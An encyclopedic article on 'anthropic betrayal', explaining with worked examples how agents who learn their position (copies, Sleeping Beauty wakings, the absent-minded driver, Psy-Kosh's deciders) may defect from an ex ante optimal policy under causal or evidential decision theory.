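# Anthropic betrayal: defecting from a coordinated strategy once one's own position is known

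## The problem and when it arises

Anthropic betrayal happens when people agree on a plan before any of them knows which role they will have, and one of them abandons it after learning their role. "Anthropic" refers here, as in philosophy and cosmology, to reasoning about which observer one is, not to the AI company. The plan may have been the best one for everyone when they made it, and abandoning it may now be best by that person's own standards.

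Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, gives a simple example in a comment under the post *Where do selfish values come from?* A machine is about to turn one selfish person into two identical copies. One copy will then choose between keeping 1 unit of pleasure for itself and giving 2 units to the other copy. If the person expects to be either copy with equal probability, a rule of keeping is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units to them beforehand, because they gain only if they are the chooser. A rule of giving is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit, because they gain only if they are the other copy. The person therefore wants the chooser to give. But the chooser, who is just as selfish, will keep, because it gets 1 unit from keeping and nothing from giving.

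| Rule | Value before the copying | Value to the copy that chooses | Value to the other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Give | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Dai concludes that an egoist who foresees this would want to become a different kind of agent before the machine starts. The egoist would sacrifice any amount less than half a unit to ensure that the chooser gives.

The example does not depend on speaking of a chance of being one copy, which may seem odd when both copies will exist and remember being the original. An egoist who regards both copies as future selves can add up what they receive, which is 1 unit under keeping and 2 under giving, so giving still ranks higher. On this reading, the egoist cares about two people before the copying, and each copy cares about only one afterwards.

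Other stakes work the same way. Let keeping bring the chooser *a* units, let giving bring the other party *b*, and let *p* be the chance of being the chooser. Beforehand a rule of keeping is worth *pa* and a rule of giving (1 − *p*)*b*, so giving is better whenever

(1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*.

Learning that one is the chooser sets *p* to 1. The condition becomes 0 > *a*, which is false for any positive *a*, however large *b* is. Before learning this, a person facing stakes of 1 and 2 favours giving for any *p* below 2/3. If *p* is only 0.1, they would favour a rule under which the chooser forgoes 1 unit so that the other party gets 0.12, since 0.9 × 0.12 is more than 0.1 × 1. A policy can therefore be best for someone beforehand and still waste most of what there is to share. If two strangers might fill the two parts, one with chance *p* of choosing and the other with chance 1 − *p*, then with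 stakes of 1 and 2 both favour a rule of giving only if *p* lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

The chooser learns its position, meaning which copy, room, awakening or income is its own. Economists call this its "type". A policy is a rule for what to do in each position the chooser might occupy. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use "plan" in nearly the same sense, for a list that fixes one move at every choice point the agent could reach. *Ex ante* means before anyone knows their position. *Interim* means after each agent has learned their own position but before they act; DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, writes "ex interim". A reversal occurs when the policy that is best ex ante prescribes an act that the agent does not judge best at the interim stage. To defect is to depart from the coordinated policy after learning one's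 position.

The problem appears in several literatures under other names, as "anthropic betrayal" is not an established term. Philosophers of self-locating belief ask what people should think and do when they don't know where in the world they are, even if they know a great deal about the world. Dynamic choice concerns series of choices that serve a person badly "even though each choice in the series seems perfectly well suited" to serving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Economists meet the problem in games with private types, where each player knows something about themselves that the others do not. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six notions of efficiency for such settings, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and whether they account for incentives.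 It finds a rule that is efficient given the incentives but that everyone in the economy might vote down. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how private information interacts with when people commit themselves. More recently, Skreta and Koessler have stated that a mechanism, meaning the rules by which a group turns what its members know into a decision, may be optimal ex ante but not at the interim stage. Ex ante and interim optimality coincide in some settings, for instance when each player has two actions and one player's action makes the same action more attractive to the others.

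### Preferences, beliefs and decisions about oneself

In the copying case, the problem arises only if the copies have indexical preferences. A preference is indexical if it contains "I", "here" or "now" in such a way that identical agents in different positions want different outcomes. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries. Similarly, two selfish copies both think "everything to me", and each wants the gain for itself.

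Selfishness need not take this form. Suppose the original person cared only about whoever wakes in the left-hand bed, and both copies inherited that preference unchanged. They would agree about every outcome, and the copy in the right-hand bed would give up its pleasure to the other without regret. Dai considers agents roughly like this, whose goals contain a detailed description of their owner from the start, and says that humans are not born with such a description. If that is right, an ordinary selfish person probably cares about whoever "I" refers to when that person thinks it.

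Position can also affect belief. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart, and each time she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

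Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probabilities for the two worlds and treats herself as a random draw from the observers in whichever world is actual. She therefore assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and Monday 3/4. SSA requires a reference class, the set of observers included in the draw. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random draw from all the observers she might be, in either world. There are three equally weighted wakings and one of them follows heads, so she assigns heads 1/3 and Monday 2/3. Philosophers call those who answer 1/2 for heads halfers and those who answer 1/3 thirders. Their dispute doesn't affect the copying case, because the machine makes two copies whatever happens and the odds of being either are even under both assumptions.

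Decision theorists also disagree about which of an act's connections with the world should count. Causal decision theorists count only what the act causes, while evidential decision theorists count whatever it is evidence for, including what an identical copy will do. They would act differently in a variant of the copying case. Both copies write down an answer before learning which of them will choose, and the experimenters later carry out the chooser's answer. A causal decision theorist reasons that their answer takes effect only if they are the chooser, in which case keeping brings them 1 and giving brings them 0, so they write "keep". An evidential decision theorist expects the other copy to write the same answer. Both writing "give" is worth 1 to each copy on average, and both writing "keep" is worth 0.5, so they write "give". Not knowing one's position is therefore not always enough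 to make an agent follow the coordinated policy.

Evidential reasoning does not help in Dai's original version either. Only one copy has a decision to make, and once it knows that, there is no parallel decision that its choice could be evidence about.

### Why an ordinary planner faces no reversal

In most planning under uncertainty, the planner has no reason to defect from the best policy after learning more. Suppose a doctor will see a test result before choosing a treatment, and the result is positive three times in ten. After a positive result, surgery is worth 8 and drugs 5. After a negative one, surgery is worth −2 and drugs 4. Of the doctor's four possible policies, the best is to operate only after a positive result, which is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2. Giving everyone drugs is worth 4.3, operating on everyone 1, and operating only after a negative result 0.1. The best policy prescribes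 the same treatment the doctor would choose anyway after seeing each result.

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Write *x* for what the agent might learn, P(*x*) for its prior probability, and V(act | *x*) for the expected utility of an act given *x*. The ex ante value of a policy is

V(policy) = Σ P(*x*) · V(act that the policy prescribes at *x* | *x*),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might learn. Each term contains one act only, the act for that *x*. One can therefore make the whole sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible on its own. P(*x*) multiplies every option at *x* by the same positive number and cannot change which of them is best. So the best policy consists of the acts that the agent would choose after learning each *x*, apart from observations of probability zero, where a policy may prescribe anything without loss.

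Grünwald and Halpern (2014) state in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that if an agent models uncertainty with a single probability distribution, the best rule chosen before receiving new information always agrees with the best choice made afterwards. They call this agreement time consistency. It is closely related to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is roughly that someone who would prefer one option to another whatever they learned should already prefer it before learning anything.

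Huttegger and Rothfus trace the connection to Howard Raiffa, who was among the first to see it, in 1968. Peter Hammond later reversed the argument and used consistency over time to justify maximising expected utility. Huttegger and Rothfus define dynamic consistency as the condition that if a plan is acceptable at the start, what remains of it is still acceptable at every later point the plan lets the agent reach. They also describe how an agent who violates this condition can lose money. A person who prefers plan A to plan B, and foresees that this preference will flip, may pay a fee to commit to A, and ends up poorer than someone with stable preferences. The half unit that the selfish person would spend before the copying is such a fee. *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans* (Grant, Roorda and Yang, 2022) starts instead with plans that a decision-maker would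 really carry out, and uses Savage's principle to address when these plans are also the best ones ex ante.

### Four conditions, and what happens without them

The sum splits up neatly into one term per observation only under certain conditions:

1. The agent's preferences over outcomes do not depend on which position they turn out to occupy.
2. Only one instance of the agent acts in any one world.
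3. Nobody responds to the policy itself, as distinct from the acts it leads to.
4. The agent's preferences obey expected utility theory.

The copying case violates the condition on preferences. The doctor measures outcomes on the same scale before and after the test, but the selfish person does not. The 2 units that make giving attractive beforehand go to the other copy, and the chooser does not value them. Armstrong allows for this in the principle of consistency on which much of his theory rests. He says an agent can commit to a future decision unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences, and he adds in a footnote that identical selfish copies count as having different preferences.

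A change in preferences causes a problem only when an act in one position affects the outcome in another, as it does between the copies. By contrast, someone who does not yet know whether they will come to like tea or coffee can plan to order whichever they like, and will later be glad to do it.

When one agent acts several times in the same world, reversals can appear with no change of preference. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows this with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin toss. Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and erase her memory each time. Each day she presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times. Always pressing Left therefore earns her $100 more than always pressing Right.

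Suppose that on any given day Beauty is sure she makes the same choice on the other two days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises the total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on them, pressing Right today raises it from nothing to $100. Either way she gains $100, so a causal decision theorist presses Right on all three days and leaves with a total of $100. Nobody disputes that she should give each day a probability of one third, so her beliefs are not at fault. An evidential decision theorist would press Left.

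Randomising is only a partial solution. If Beauty may press Right with some fixed probability, independently each day, her best policy is to do so about 15 per cent of the time, which brings her about $221 on average. At exactly that rate, a causal decision theorist has no reason to depart from the policy on any given day. But she would also have no reason to depart from a policy of always pressing Right. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a general result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. They showed that where the only dependence is between exact copies, the ex ante best policy is always among those on which a causal decision theorist with a thirder's beliefs could settle. Worse policies may be among them too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) makes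 this precise for games in which a player forgets. It proves that the policies on which such a thirder could settle are the ones that pass a standard first-order test for a maximum. Every true maximum passes that test, but so do some policies that are far from the best.

The reason is that a causal decision theorist making one decision holds the other decisions fixed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) illustrates this with the absent-minded driver, who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home but cannot tell the two exits apart. A driver who follows causal decision theory assumes that changing their mind at one exit makes no difference to what happens at the other, even though they decide at both with the same information.

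Waking Beauty several times causes no problem if her acts do not interact. Conitzer calls a game additive if what Beauty does on one day does not affect how many times she wakes later or what she knows when she does, and if the payoff of each act does not depend on her other acts. He proves that in such games a causal decision theorist who is a thirder always gets the best ex ante result, while a halfer sometimes does not.

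In Armstrong's version of Sleeping Beauty, for example, Beauty is offered a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. If she always buys at *x* pounds, her expected profit on Sunday is ½ · 2(1 − *x*) − ½ · *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so buying is the right policy at any price below about 67p. A thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she buys at exactly those prices when she considers each coupon separately. A halfer who reasons causally refuses to pay more than 50p, so at 60p she passes up an expected profit of 10p.

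The proof repeats the state-by-state argument. Conitzer groups Beauty's wakings by what she knows at each one. Within a group, each waking contributes to the ex ante total in proportion to the probability of the coin result that led to it, and a thirder assigns credences in the same proportions.

A halfer can still reach the right answer by reasoning evidentially, because buying now is evidence of buying at the other waking too, which doubles the stake after tails. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist with SSA generally acts like a causal one with SIA. Combining evidential reasoning with SIA counts the extra waking twice, and this double counting lies behind the green-room dilemma, in which copies who share one goal wake in rooms of different colours. The proof that evidential reasoning without an anthropic update is optimal ex ante requires the agent to care about others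 in the same epistemic situation as much as about themselves, as DiGiovanni points out, so it does not cover selfish copies.

Newcomb's problem breaks the condition that nobody responds to the agent's policy. In the version Cooper and colleagues use, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An agent who could choose a policy before the prediction would choose to take only the opaque box. But once the boxes are in front of them, an agent who counts only what the act causes will take both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000. Even if the predictor is only 75 per cent accurate, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, while a policy of taking both is worth $251,000.

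What the agent finds on arrival now depends on the policy, so one can no longer maximise the terms of the sum one at a time. How early "before" has to be is open to argument. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist will favour taking both boxes at every point in life. Evidential decision theorists take one box and avoid this particular reversal, but they still face one in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin has fallen one way and, had it fallen the other, would have rewarded only those who pay.

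Several writers have tried to recast Newcomb's problem as a question about position. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether they are the person in front of the boxes or the simulation. A simulated agent who takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even on a causal view. Cooper and colleagues prove that such beliefs can make the ex ante best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist in a wide class of problems, as long as the behaviour of the predictor, or of whoever else depends on the agent, varies smoothly with the agent's policy. When that behaviour changes abruptly, there are cases where no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy acceptable. The calculation also assumes that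 a simulated agent cares about money that somebody else will collect. A simulation with indexically selfish preferences would not, so the problem in the copying case also arises in Newcomb's problem.

Preferences that depart from expected utility theory can produce a reversal even with one agent, one position and no predictor. Grünwald and Halpern show that someone who guards against the worst case over a set of probability distributions may plan one act for a given observation, then want another after making that observation. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, traces such inconsistencies to violations of the sure-thing principle. Expected utility theory also rests on the axiom of independence, which says that a preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Dai, in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*,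 doubts that this axiom makes sense when people are uncertain about who or where they are. On that view, a person's preferences could depart from expected utility theory simply because they don't know which copy they are.

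## Shared goals: when learning one's position changes beliefs

The copies in Dai's example come into conflict because each wants the gain for itself. But agents who want exactly the same thing can also abandon a policy they all favoured, because learning their position can change what they believe about the world. When many agents act on the changed belief, the combined result can be bad for the goal they share.

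### The green-room dilemma

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, set out the standard example in 2009. An experimenter will turn one person into twenty copies, using an unknown binary digit of pi as the coin flip. If it comes up heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it comes up tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each green-room copy and take $3 from each red-room copy. This happens only if all the copies asked say yes. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own, so each wants the largest total.

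After heads, the exchange brings the group 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. After tails, it brings 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52. Ex ante, a policy of saying yes in a green room is therefore worth

½ × 12 + ½ × (−52) = −$20.

Refusing is worth nothing, so the person wants the copies to refuse. Now one of them wakes and sees green walls. Eighteen copies in twenty see green after heads and only two in twenty after tails, so by Bayes' rule the copy raises its probability of heads from 50 to 90 per cent. It also assumes that the others in green rooms will answer as it does, since they are identical and face the same question. Saying yes now looks worth

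0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = $5.60.

Every copy in a green room can do this calculation, so they all say yes, and the group accepts a deal that the original person valued at −$20.

Yudkowsky's second version rules out self-interest as the explanation by replacing the money, which goes to some copies and not to others, with paperclips. The agents now care only about how many paperclips exist. If those in green rooms say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, and if their answers differ he destroys five. Before the agents see their rooms, the expected value of saying yes is ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 paperclip. For an agent in a green room, it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. All twenty agents rank every outcome the same way throughout, and only their probabilities change.

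Whether the probability of heads should rise to 90 per cent depends on the belief rule. SIA raises it to 90 per cent because heads puts nine times as many observers in green rooms. SSA does the same if the reference class contains all twenty copies. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes SSA with a minimal reference class, which only excludes worlds where nobody makes the observation in question. Somebody wakes in a green room whichever way the coin lands, so under this rule the probability of heads stays at 50 per cent and the copy refuses.

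Yudkowsky took the dilemma as an argument that agents will not want their future selves to update on anthropic evidence. He was uneasy about this because, without such updates, it is hard to explain why one should not conclude that one is a Boltzmann brain, a momentary mind formed by random fluctuations of matter.

### The same reversal without copies

The commenter Psy-Kosh replied that the dilemma arises without any copying. Twenty ordinary people could agree on a strategy and then each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red. Those who drew green marbles would answer the question.

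Later discussion mostly uses a simpler form. Ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They discuss what to do and go to separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. He then picks "deciders" at random from the ten, one if the coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but nothing about anyone else, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives the following amounts.

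| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Ex ante average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Cannot happen | $0 | – |

The ten agree to say nay. One of them, Ana, then hears that she is a decider. Hearing this was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so she now gives tails a probability of 90 per cent. Yea looks worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, compared with $700 for nay.

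Ana's belief is much harder to fault than the copy's. She existed before the toss, she has a name and a past, and she has learned an ordinary fact about herself. Even with the minimal reference class, her credence rises to 90 per cent, because a world where Ana hears that she is not a decider does not contain her observation that she is one. So the reversal can arise without duplicates or a special way of updating on one's own existence. It does require that several people's answers jointly determine one outcome, and that the number of deciders depends on the fact they are unsure about.

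Ana's information would be valuable to somebody else. Suppose an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random and then answers for the whole group, saying yea on finding a decider and nay otherwise. The charity receives, on average,

½ × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 700) + ½ × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 700) = $805.

The outsider does better than $700 because they sometimes find a non-decider and say nay, mostly after heads. The group cannot do this because there is always at least one decider and every decider hears the same thing, so under the rule "say yea if you are a decider" the group says yea whether the coin lands heads or tails. What Ana learns is new to her but cannot help the group choose between yea and nay.

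Ana's expected payoff also depends on what she expects the other deciders to do. If they all say nay, her yea breaks unanimity after tails and is worth only 0.1 × 100 = $10. If they all say yea, her yea is worth $910 and her nay only 0.1 × 700 = $70. A causal decision theorist who trusts the others to keep the agreement will therefore keep it too, even when she is 90 per cent confident of tails. Ana can expect $910 from yea only if she thinks the others will switch along with her. An evidential decision theorist may well think so, because all the deciders have the same reasons and the same goal.

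### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already been arguing about a similar case for more than a decade. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the absent-minded driver, who needs to take the second of two exits but cannot tell them apart. The second exit has a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and driving past both means a night in a motel, with a payoff of 1.

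Without a way to randomise, the driver can only plan to exit, which yields 0, or to continue, which yields 1. The driver therefore plans to continue. Because this plan leads through both junctions, a driver at a junction thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein stress how odd this is, since the driver always knew that a junction would come and wants the same things as before. The new plan does not hold up either, because a driver who exits for this reason would have exited at the first junction, and so must be there now, where exiting yields 0.

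Suppose the driver can randomise, and continues with probability *p* at each junction. The plan is worth

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver following the plan reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so at a junction they should give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If they now reconsider *p* with that belief, its value appears to be

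0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. The formula puts the switch from 2/3 to 1/3 at a gain from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who really continues with probability 1/3 at each junction averages only 1, less than the 4/3 they started with.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answer that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. On their account, the driver has to take the behaviour at the other junction as given, as a causal decision theorist would. Suppose that behaviour is to continue with probability 2/3. Continuing at the first junction then leads to the second, where the driver can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

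| Choice now | At the first junction (0.6) | At the second junction (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two choices are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. At any other value of *p*, one choice would be better than the other. The apparent gain came from changing behaviour at both junctions while keeping a belief that matched the old behaviour.

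In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded by Aumann and his co-authors, who had treated control over the other junction as a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that a change of mind is a single event, with no bearing on what the same driver does later in identical circumstances. They also describe a rival approach, in which the driver's choice governs the present junction and any later one. The only stable plan is then to exit with probability 5/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19, less than the best plan gives.

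Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that the solution depends on randomising, because without it no plan passes the test that Aumann and his co-authors propose. A driver who expects to continue at the other junction prefers to exit here, for an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1, while one who expects to exit there prefers to continue here, for 4 rather than 0. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise, and see no reason why a rational person must have a randomising device available.

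The driver can also represent a group rather than a single forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein recall John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests but act at different moments, and whose head office has to keep their instructions simple. *Imperfect-Recall Games* likewise treats the driver's problem and games between teams as one class of problem. The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem are such a team, except that the coin determines how many of them act.

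### Counting the deciders twice

In each of these cases, the agent gives extra weight to worlds with many deciders, then credits itself with everything the deciders achieve together. Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of a world *w*, *n*(*w*) the number of deciders in it, and U(*w*) the total result if they all say yes. Ex ante, saying yes is worth

Σ P(*w*) · U(*w*).

A decider who has updated gives each world a probability proportional to P(*w*) · *n*(*w*). If they also assume that the others will answer alike, they multiply this by the whole of U(*w*), and arrive at

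Σ P(*w*) · *n*(*w*) · U(*w*) ÷ Σ P(*w*) · *n*(*w*).

In the green rooms, this is (½ × 18 × 12 − ½ × 2 × 52) ÷ 10 = 56 ÷ 10 = $5.60. The 18 copies after heads produce $12 between them, but the calculation includes that $12 once for each copy.

The sum would be correct if each yes set off a separate exchange. Heads would then bring 18 exchanges worth $12 each and tails two exchanges costing $52 each, for an average gain of $56. Saying yes would be the best policy both ex ante and in a green room. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, contains a bet of this additive kind. A passenger can buy a $30 ticket at each junction, and every ticket pays $100 if the car ends up at the last of three destinations, which happens a quarter of the time. The passenger is right to refuse a ticket at the start, when its expected payout is only $25. But the passenger is also right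 to buy one at every junction, which earns $5 on average, because the car reaches the second junction only when the chance of winning has risen to a half.

An evidential decision theorist in the driver's position makes exactly this mistake. A commenter under Dai's post assumes that the driver makes the same choice at both junctions and that the probability of being at the first, 1/(1 + *p*), varies with that choice. The apparent value is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. The commenter explains that this formula counts a trip through both junctions twice, although it pays only once. Choosing this *p* earns about 1.28 on average, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

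One way to restore "no" is to divide the responsibility. Yudkowsky reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this to him in conversation. After heads, a green-room copy is one of 18 who bring about the result, so it claims 1/18 of the $12. After tails, it claims half of the $52 loss. Saying yes is then worth

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = 0.6 − 2.6 = −$2.

In the paperclip version, the same method gives 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1. In Psy-Kosh's problem, it gives Ana 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 for yea and 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140 for nay. The division cancels *n*(*w*), so the ranking always agrees with the ex ante one. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, and it does seem designed to produce the right answer. If all 18 copies must say yes, the whole $12 depends on each copy's answer.

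The device has a more natural reading under a different rule, where the experimenter draws one green-room answer at random and acts only on that answer. A copy's answer then counts with probability 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. The probability that the coin fell heads and this copy's answer counts is 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.05, and for tails it is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. The copy's probability of heads, given that its answer counts, therefore returns to 50 per cent.

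Another way is to remove *n*(*w*) from the beliefs. With the minimal reference class, a copy in a green room still assigns 50 per cent to heads. If it then reasons evidentially and counts the total payoff, it gets ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20, which is the ex ante value.

Causal decision theorists can keep the 90 per cent and correct the other half of the sum. Suppose a copy treats the others' answers as independent of its own, and thinks each of them says yes with probability *r*. Its own yes makes a difference only if everyone else in a green room says yes too, which happens with probability *r*¹⁷ after heads and *r* after tails. The gain from saying yes is

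0.9 × 12 × *r*¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × *r* = 10.8*r*¹⁷ − 5.2*r*.

This is negative unless *r* is above about 0.955, because the copy would need 17 other people to say yes after heads and only one after tails. So the copy refuses if it has any real doubt that the others will accept.

As in Three Awakenings, though, causal reasoning does not guarantee the best policy. If all the copies say yes with probability *r*, the ex ante value is 6*r*¹⁸ − 26*r*². The slope of this curve is 108*r*¹⁷ − 52*r*, exactly ten times a copy's gain from saying yes. A causal copy with updated beliefs therefore always favours the direction in which a small change in *r* would improve the policy. The curve's highest value is 0, at *r* = 0, but near *r* = 1 it slopes upwards to −$20, so copies who are all sure that the others will say yes have no reason to switch to no.

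### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

These repairs suggest that the updated belief and the evidential assumption each make sense without the other. In 2010, the philosopher R. A. Briggs used Dutch books to argue for a similar conclusion about Sleeping Beauty. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. It counts against the person's reasoning only if the bookmaker doesn't deceive them about which bets are coming.

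Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a Dutch book against halfers. In a version with convenient numbers, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers her another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. A causal halfer values this second bet at ½ × 11 − ½ × 9 = $1 and accepts. She ends up losing $2 whether the coin lands heads (−13 + 11) or tails, when she takes the second bet twice (16 − 2 × 9).

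Briggs's own Dutch book works against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and the waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. An evidential thirder expects to take the waking bet on both days after tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 = $1.67. She accepts it, and again loses $2 overall whichever way the coin lands. Each kind of Beauty values the two waking bets as follows.

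| Beauty's reasoning | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| Causal thirder | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| Evidential thirder | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

Causal thirders and evidential halfers refuse both, just as they price Armstrong's coupons correctly. They double the tails payoff once, while causal halfers never double it and evidential thirders double it twice.

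Briggs also proved that, under some assumptions, neither of the two safe pairings is open to a Dutch book. Beauty must be certain that she will bet the same way at wakings she cannot tell apart, and accepting a bet must give her no evidence about the coin. The evidential halfer must also still give heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. David Lewis, who first defended halfing, held that she should then move to 2/3, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against that. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* extends the two kinds of belief to all single-player games with forgetting, and pairs the generalised form of this stricter halfing with evidential decision theory. In the driver's case, a halfer of this kind leaves each complete route at its prior probability, so the evidential driver again maximises 4*p* − 3*p*² and gets *p* = 2/3.

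However, Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a set of bets that guarantees a loss for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. He assumes that an agent's act is evidence about what she would do at other decision points where her information is different but "symmetric".

A coloured version of Sleeping Beauty shows why this matters. After tails, Beauty sees a red card at one waking and a blue card at the other, in random order. After heads, she wakes once and sees either colour with equal probability. Suppose she sees red. A red card was certain to appear at some waking after tails but had only an even chance of appearing after heads, so even the minimal reference class gives tails a probability of 2/3. The colour is irrelevant to any bet on the coin, and Beauty can be confident that she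 would choose the same way on seeing blue. If she reasons evidentially, she counts both wakings after tails, as the evidential thirder does, and she too loses $2 on Briggs's bets.

Psy-Kosh's problem has the same structure. Ana's information differs from that of the other deciders, if only because they have different names, but their situations are symmetric and they are likely to choose alike. The minimal reference class helps exact copies by stopping them from updating, but it cannot stop Ana from updating. People who are similar but not identical can therefore face the reversal under any of the belief rules, if they treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will do.

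### Updating in spite of the conflict

DiGiovanni defends the pairing that Briggs's bets exploit, and thinks that an evidential decision theorist may accept SIA, or SSA with a broad reference class, and accept the consequences. What Beauty should do depends on which acts are available to her. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that taking both bets loses money, and commits to taking only the first. If she cannot, she still has a decision to make when she wakes, and she has grounds for thinking tails more likely. She then judges the second bet to be a good one, whatever she did on Sunday. Philosophers also dispute whether a foreseeable loss would still show that she is irrational.

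The double-counting objection also applies when no loss is certain. DiGiovanni quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true, when the statement had even odds beforehand. Most people would now bet on it at 99 per cent and no higher. But suppose many copies of the agent consult such calculators. An evidential decision theorist with SIA becomes 99 per cent confident, then also counts 99 copies in every hundred making this bet if the statement is true, against one in a hundred if it is false. They would therefore risk $999 to win $1. Judged from the prior, with both cases equally likely, the policy wins $99 per hundred copies if the statement is true and loses $999 if it is false.

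DiGiovanni replies that there is no principled objection to considering both factors, since one concerns how likely each world is and the other concerns how much one's decision settles within it. Dropping the update because it works badly with evidential decision theory would mean choosing one's beliefs about the world to suit one's decision theory. Someone unsure which decision theory is right would then have to adjust how far they update to match their confidence in each theory. Their beliefs would also depend on whether they were altruistic, since the double counting arises only for people who care about what the other copies receive.

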